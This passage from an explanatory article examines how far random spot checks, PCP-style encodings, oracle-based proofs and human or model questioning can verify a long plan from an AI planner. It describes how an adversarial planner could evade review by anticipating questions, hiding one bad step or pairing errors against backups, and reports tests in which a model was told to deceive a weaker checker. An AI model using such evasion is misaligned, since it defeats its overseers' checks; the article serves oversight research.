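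Rewinding also doesn't stop the planner from foreseeing questions. After every restore, it still has the predictions it made before the company saved its state, along with any answers it prepared. Suppose the engineer always asks the planner to defend step 3,118, then restores it and asks for the safe load. A planner that expects this can settle on 500 amps from the start. Its answers will agree every time, and step 3,119 will never come up. One of Barnes and colleagues' readers had raised the same problem with cross-examination, noting that a player who could predict the rest of the debate could choose an answer to fit what was coming.

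The planner does lose the chance to learn during the review, because it is restored before each question and answers each one as if it were the first. In an ordinary conversation, 20 questions about transformers might help it predict that the next one will be about transformers too.

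## How many flaws would random questions about a fixed plan catch?

The number of flaws caught depends mostly on how many the plan contains. Suppose the planner has submitted its final plan, 100 different steps have been picked at random from its 10,000, and the engineer recognises every bad step on reading it.

| Bad steps in the plan | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
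|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 63.6% | 294 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 59 |

The length of the plan hardly matters if the share of bad steps stays the same. With 1% of steps bad, 100 checks would do almost as well on a plan of ten million steps as on a much shorter one.

If all 100 checked steps are fine, the engineer can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the plan's steps are bad, because a plan with 294 bad steps would pass only about one review in 20. Such a check is useful against a careless planner, which probably makes many mistakes, and finding one is a warning about the rest. It is nearly useless against a planner that hides a single wrong relay setting.

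The company can improve these odds by having programs check every step they can and saving the random questions for the rest. A program can compare every relay setting with the fault study in seconds. If programs fully check 9,000 of the steps, the engineer can draw 100 from the remaining 1,000, and the chance of finding a single flaw among those 1,000 rises to 10%. Mathematical proofs allow far better odds.

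### Spreading one error over the whole text

The colouring proof has the same weakness as the plan. In a network with 10,000 lines, there may be only one line that joins two dots of the same colour, and a verifier who picks one line at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. In 1992, complexity theorists proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which gets around this weakness.

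The theorem provides a mechanical way to turn any network into a larger one. If the original network has a valid colouring, so does the new one. If it doesn't, every colouring of the new network has at least a fixed share of bad lines. If that share were 1%, checking 300 random lines would expose a false claim about 95% of the time, whatever the network's size.

*Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) describes the same effect for logical formulas made up of many small conditions. If no solution exists, any proposed solution violates a fixed share of the conditions, so a verifier has to test only a few. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, every certificate for a problem in NP can take a form that a verifier can check with high confidence in constant time.

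The spreading comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose the plan were just 10,000 numbers. Working modulo a prime just above a million, the planner could find the polynomial of degree at most 9,999 that takes these values at the points 0 to 9,999, then write out its values at a million points. Two plans that differ in one number give different polynomials, which agree at 9,999 points at most. Changing one relay setting would therefore change about 99% of the million entries.

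This alone doesn't help the engineer, who has no correct version to compare the entries with. The encoding used in the PCP theorem also includes the rules that the text must obey, so that a test of a few entries can reveal a violation. The verifier must also catch a prover whose million numbers don't belong to any such polynomial. Some codes allow a reader to detect such errors from a few random symbols. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* explains that the chance of detection is proportional to how far the text is from a valid one.

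### Judgement that cannot be opened up

To encode a rule, someone has to write it as a formula. That is easy for "relay B waits 0.3 seconds longer than relay A". Nobody has a formula for "this night's work is safe with the crew available", so the only way to check that is to ask an engineer.

Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind an oracle. A theorem relativises if it remains true no matter which oracle the prover and the verifier can both consult. Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE does not relativise.

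In sum-check, for example, the variables in the original problem are all 0 or 1, but the verifier tests the polynomial at other points, such as 78. An engineer can judge whether the work is safe with line 11 off (0) or on (1), but has no answer for line 11 at 78. If the claim depends on the engineer's judgement, the verifier can't get the value it needs. Chen and colleagues quote a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Debate does relativise, because the opposing AI leads the judge to one disputed step without any encoding.

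Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, with a single prover, no interactive proof of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the oracle's answers are random and the result depends on every one of them. The verifier can't infer any answer from the others, so it has to check them all.

A plan that one bad step can ruin is in much the same position, so the 1% in the table is not just the result of asking simple questions. A better method may exist because an engineer's judgements aren't random, but it would have to use a known pattern in them.

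### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues obtain guarantees in two special cases. The first covers robust computations, as in the later work on rewinding, with ε as the largest fraction of wrong answers that the result can survive. The simplest version of their protocol works like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
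2. It commits to this record with a Merkle tree.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover open them, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because the computation would still have given the correct result with fewer errors. The sample misses all of the wrong answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 13.6%. Repeating the test reduces this probability.

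With ε at 2%, the verifier needs 100 human judgements however long the computation is, and that is the grid engineer's whole budget. But if the result can tolerate only one wrong answer in 10,000, the formula gives 20,000 judgements, twice the number of steps in the plan.

Robustness is also demanding because one wrong answer can change the questions that come after it. For example, a wrong fault current can lead to wrong settings in 50 relays. Chen and colleagues count this as one error and let the later questions follow from it, so the result has to hold despite the errors and all their consequences.

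They think many tasks could meet the condition. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few wrong judgements could overturn means little. A company could also add redundancy by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust, and they have not tested their protocols in practice.

Parts of the grid plan are probably robust. For example, an estimate of the total cost barely changes if a few of its 10,000 entries are slightly off. But the claim that every step is safe is fragile, because one wrong answer reverses it. Asking three engineers about each step would reduce their mistakes, but the claim would still be fragile. With 100 or 200 judgements, the company can establish only the weaker claim that few of the steps are bad.

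Backup equipment helps less against deliberate errors than against independent mistakes. Suppose a district loses power only if a relay and its backup both have wrong settings. If the planner makes independent mistakes in 1% of settings, both settings in a pair are wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But a robust result must hold for the worst possible choice of errors, and an adversarial planner can put two errors in the same pair. The plan then has two bad steps, and 100 random checks find at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

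The second case needs no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. A single wrong answer makes the answer polynomial differ from the correct one almost everywhere, so the verifier can expose it by comparing the two at one random point, which takes a single question to the oracle.

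Nobody knows how to write an engineer's judgement as such a polynomial. But a database can be converted into one, so the planner could in principle prove that it had copied every figure correctly from the company's records. Someone the company trusts would still have to compute the polynomial's value at the random point, which requires reading through the whole database. For records of ordinary size, a program that compares every figure would be simpler.

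### How much a passed check is worth

Chen and colleagues define correctness by human answers. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as a verifier who can make mistakes, and they work out how many passed checks justify accepting a claim.

In the conference example, a schedule with a conflict violates at least one of the J requirements on the organizer's list, so checking one at random will reveal a violation with probability at least 1/J. The schedule therefore passes a single check with probability at most 1 − 1/J, or at most 1 − c/J if the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c.

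The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check raises the score slightly by dividing it by the false-pass bound. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organizer accepts only when the score reaches 20.

This works because, if the schedule is bad, the score after a check is on average no higher than before, whatever the model answers. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts such a game with €1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, however long the game lasts. The organizer can therefore look at the score after every check and stop as soon as it is high enough. Questions that only clarify something don't change the score, but they take time.

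Zhang and colleagues give the example of a schedule with ten sessions. Each session needs one availability check, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs two checks for clashes, which makes 100 requirements. If the organizer checks correctly 90% of the time, the false-pass bound is 0.991. Twenty passed checks then raise the score to only about 1.2, and it takes 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20.

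A good schedule would almost never pass this review if every mistake by the organizer led to a rejection. Its guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.9^332, less than one in a trillion. Even if the model always answered perfectly, a good schedule would be guaranteed to pass 80% of the time only if the organizer made at most about one mistake in 1,300 checks.

Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would settle the matter if the organizer made no mistakes, whereas independent random draws often repeat a requirement. Checking each requirement once would also be quicker for the grid. With 10,000 requirements and 90% reliability, the engineer would need more than 33,000 passed random checks.

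The method works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two tables of numbers, exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with 20-by-20 tables, five tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, after allowing for human mistakes. A person who multiplied the tables directly would have a 6.2% chance of getting it wrong, which misses the 5% target. But these figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the target.

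If every dangerous plan for the grid violated at least 1% of the requirements, the engineer would need only 332 passed checks instead of 33,000. The PCP theorem creates such a gap artificially, but ordinary engineering requirements don't guarantee one.

### Mixing random checks with hunches

A reviewer who notices something odd will want to follow it up. Zhang and colleagues allow this if the reviewer fixes in advance the probability that each question will be drawn at random from the full list. The rest of the time, the reviewer can ask any question prompted by the conversation. The planner sees each question but isn't told whether it was drawn at random, so it can't answer the random ones more carefully.

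The guarantee then comes entirely from the random questions. In the schedule example, if one question in five is random, the organizer needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332. The follow-up questions may find most of the conflicts in practice, but they don't count toward the guarantee because nobody can prove how often they would.

If the grid engineer makes only 50 of the 100 checks random, the loss depends on how common the flaws are. If the plan has one bad step, the guaranteed chance of finding it falls from 1% to 0.5%. The other 50 checks, chosen from experience, could easily make up for that unless the planner has foreseen them. If the plan has 100 bad steps, the guaranteed chance of finding at least one falls from 63.6% to about 39%, a much bigger loss. Random checks are therefore most valuable against common mistakes.

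### Tests with models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues also report tests in which one language model questioned another, some of them taken from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*. The model being questioned gives an answer and a few supporting claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the questioner accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim that looks weakest.

The main test used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answers. Answers that Sonnet had never changed and Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest.

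To test deception, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, the checker, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Results were weaker on 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at checking GPT-5.5, accepting 37% of its wrong first answers and 73% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. An engineer reviewing a plan beyond their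 expertise might do the same.

These tests don't measure the protocol's guarantee. The checker had no complete list of requirements, chose nothing at random, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking any questions. The rates of 6% and 9% apply only to the two sets of instructions tested, so a planner with a better strategy might succeed far more often. The tests also don't show how reliably a person carries out a check. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees don't transfer to such models.

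### When people ask the questions

Experiments with human questioners have not tested random checks of a fixed text. Most use a format called consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an answer, often an assigned one, and a less knowledgeable judge asks questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Zhang and colleagues, summarising the studies from 2023 and 2024, report that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

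In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to detect its errors. One was to ask the model about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, a simple form of rewinding.

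Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, for a total of 192 cases. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, but in 20 of those the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in others the participant relied on luck or prior knowledge. Recchia and colleagues found 40 in which the participant had drawn out a contradiction or worked out the answer by probing. Questioning therefore overcame the model's error in about one case in five, with a model that wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

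These results conflict with a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy will be less useful as models come to know more than the people who question them.

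Stronger models have since made the task harder. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned answer to a question about little-known scientific and technical developments. When human judges questioned the model over three rounds, a format called consultancy, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, essentially no change. People who instead read a debate between two copies of the model improved from 41% to 58%.

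In all these experiments, the judge mainly had to decide whether the AI's account was convincing. The grid engineer can compare an answer with a fixed plan and the company's own records, which should make the task easier, but we don't know by how much. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that could find out. Three groups would have the same total time. One would review a claim in a single pass, another would check small pieces of indexed evidence, and the third would get the same evidence by asking for it. Comparing the last two groups would show whether conversation helps beyond making the evidence accessible.

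### Flaws that no requirement covers

Suppose the plan switches off the line that powers a mobile phone mast on a night when repair crews depend on the mast. Every relay setting still agrees with the fault study, and no hospital is left on a single line. If the list doesn't mention communications, the engineer could ask every question on it without finding the problem.

This difficulty doesn't arise with a conference schedule, because a conflict is by definition a violation of one of the listed requirements. The word "safe" has no such definition. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees apply only to the claim as the reviewer has formalised it.

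The engineer can partly make up for this by drawing steps as well as requirements, and reading each step for any kind of flaw. The chance of finding an unlisted flaw in a single step is then 1% times the chance that the engineer recognises it. The phone mast problem is harder to catch, because neither the switch-off nor the repair work is wrong by itself. If the engineer reads every drawn step together with the other work planned for that night, drawing either one will show both, and the chance of that rises to about 2%. But the extra reading leaves less time for other checks.

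Other people, or a second AI, can suggest requirements that the engineer missed. The planner shouldn't be free to add its own, even though a longer list looks more thorough. If it added 100 trivial requirements to a list of 100, the number of passed checks needed in the schedule example would rise from 332 to 665.

The company can also estimate how many requirements are missing by having two engineers write their lists separately. Suppose one lists 80 requirements, the other lists 75, and 60 appear on both. The second engineer found three-quarters of the first one's requirements, so the second list probably contains about three-quarters of all the requirements, or 75 out of 100. The two lists together contain 95, which leaves about five that neither engineer thought of. But this assumes that what one engineer overlooks is unrelated to what the other overlooks. If both trained at the same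 company and neither has had to think about phone masts, the number they both missed is higher.
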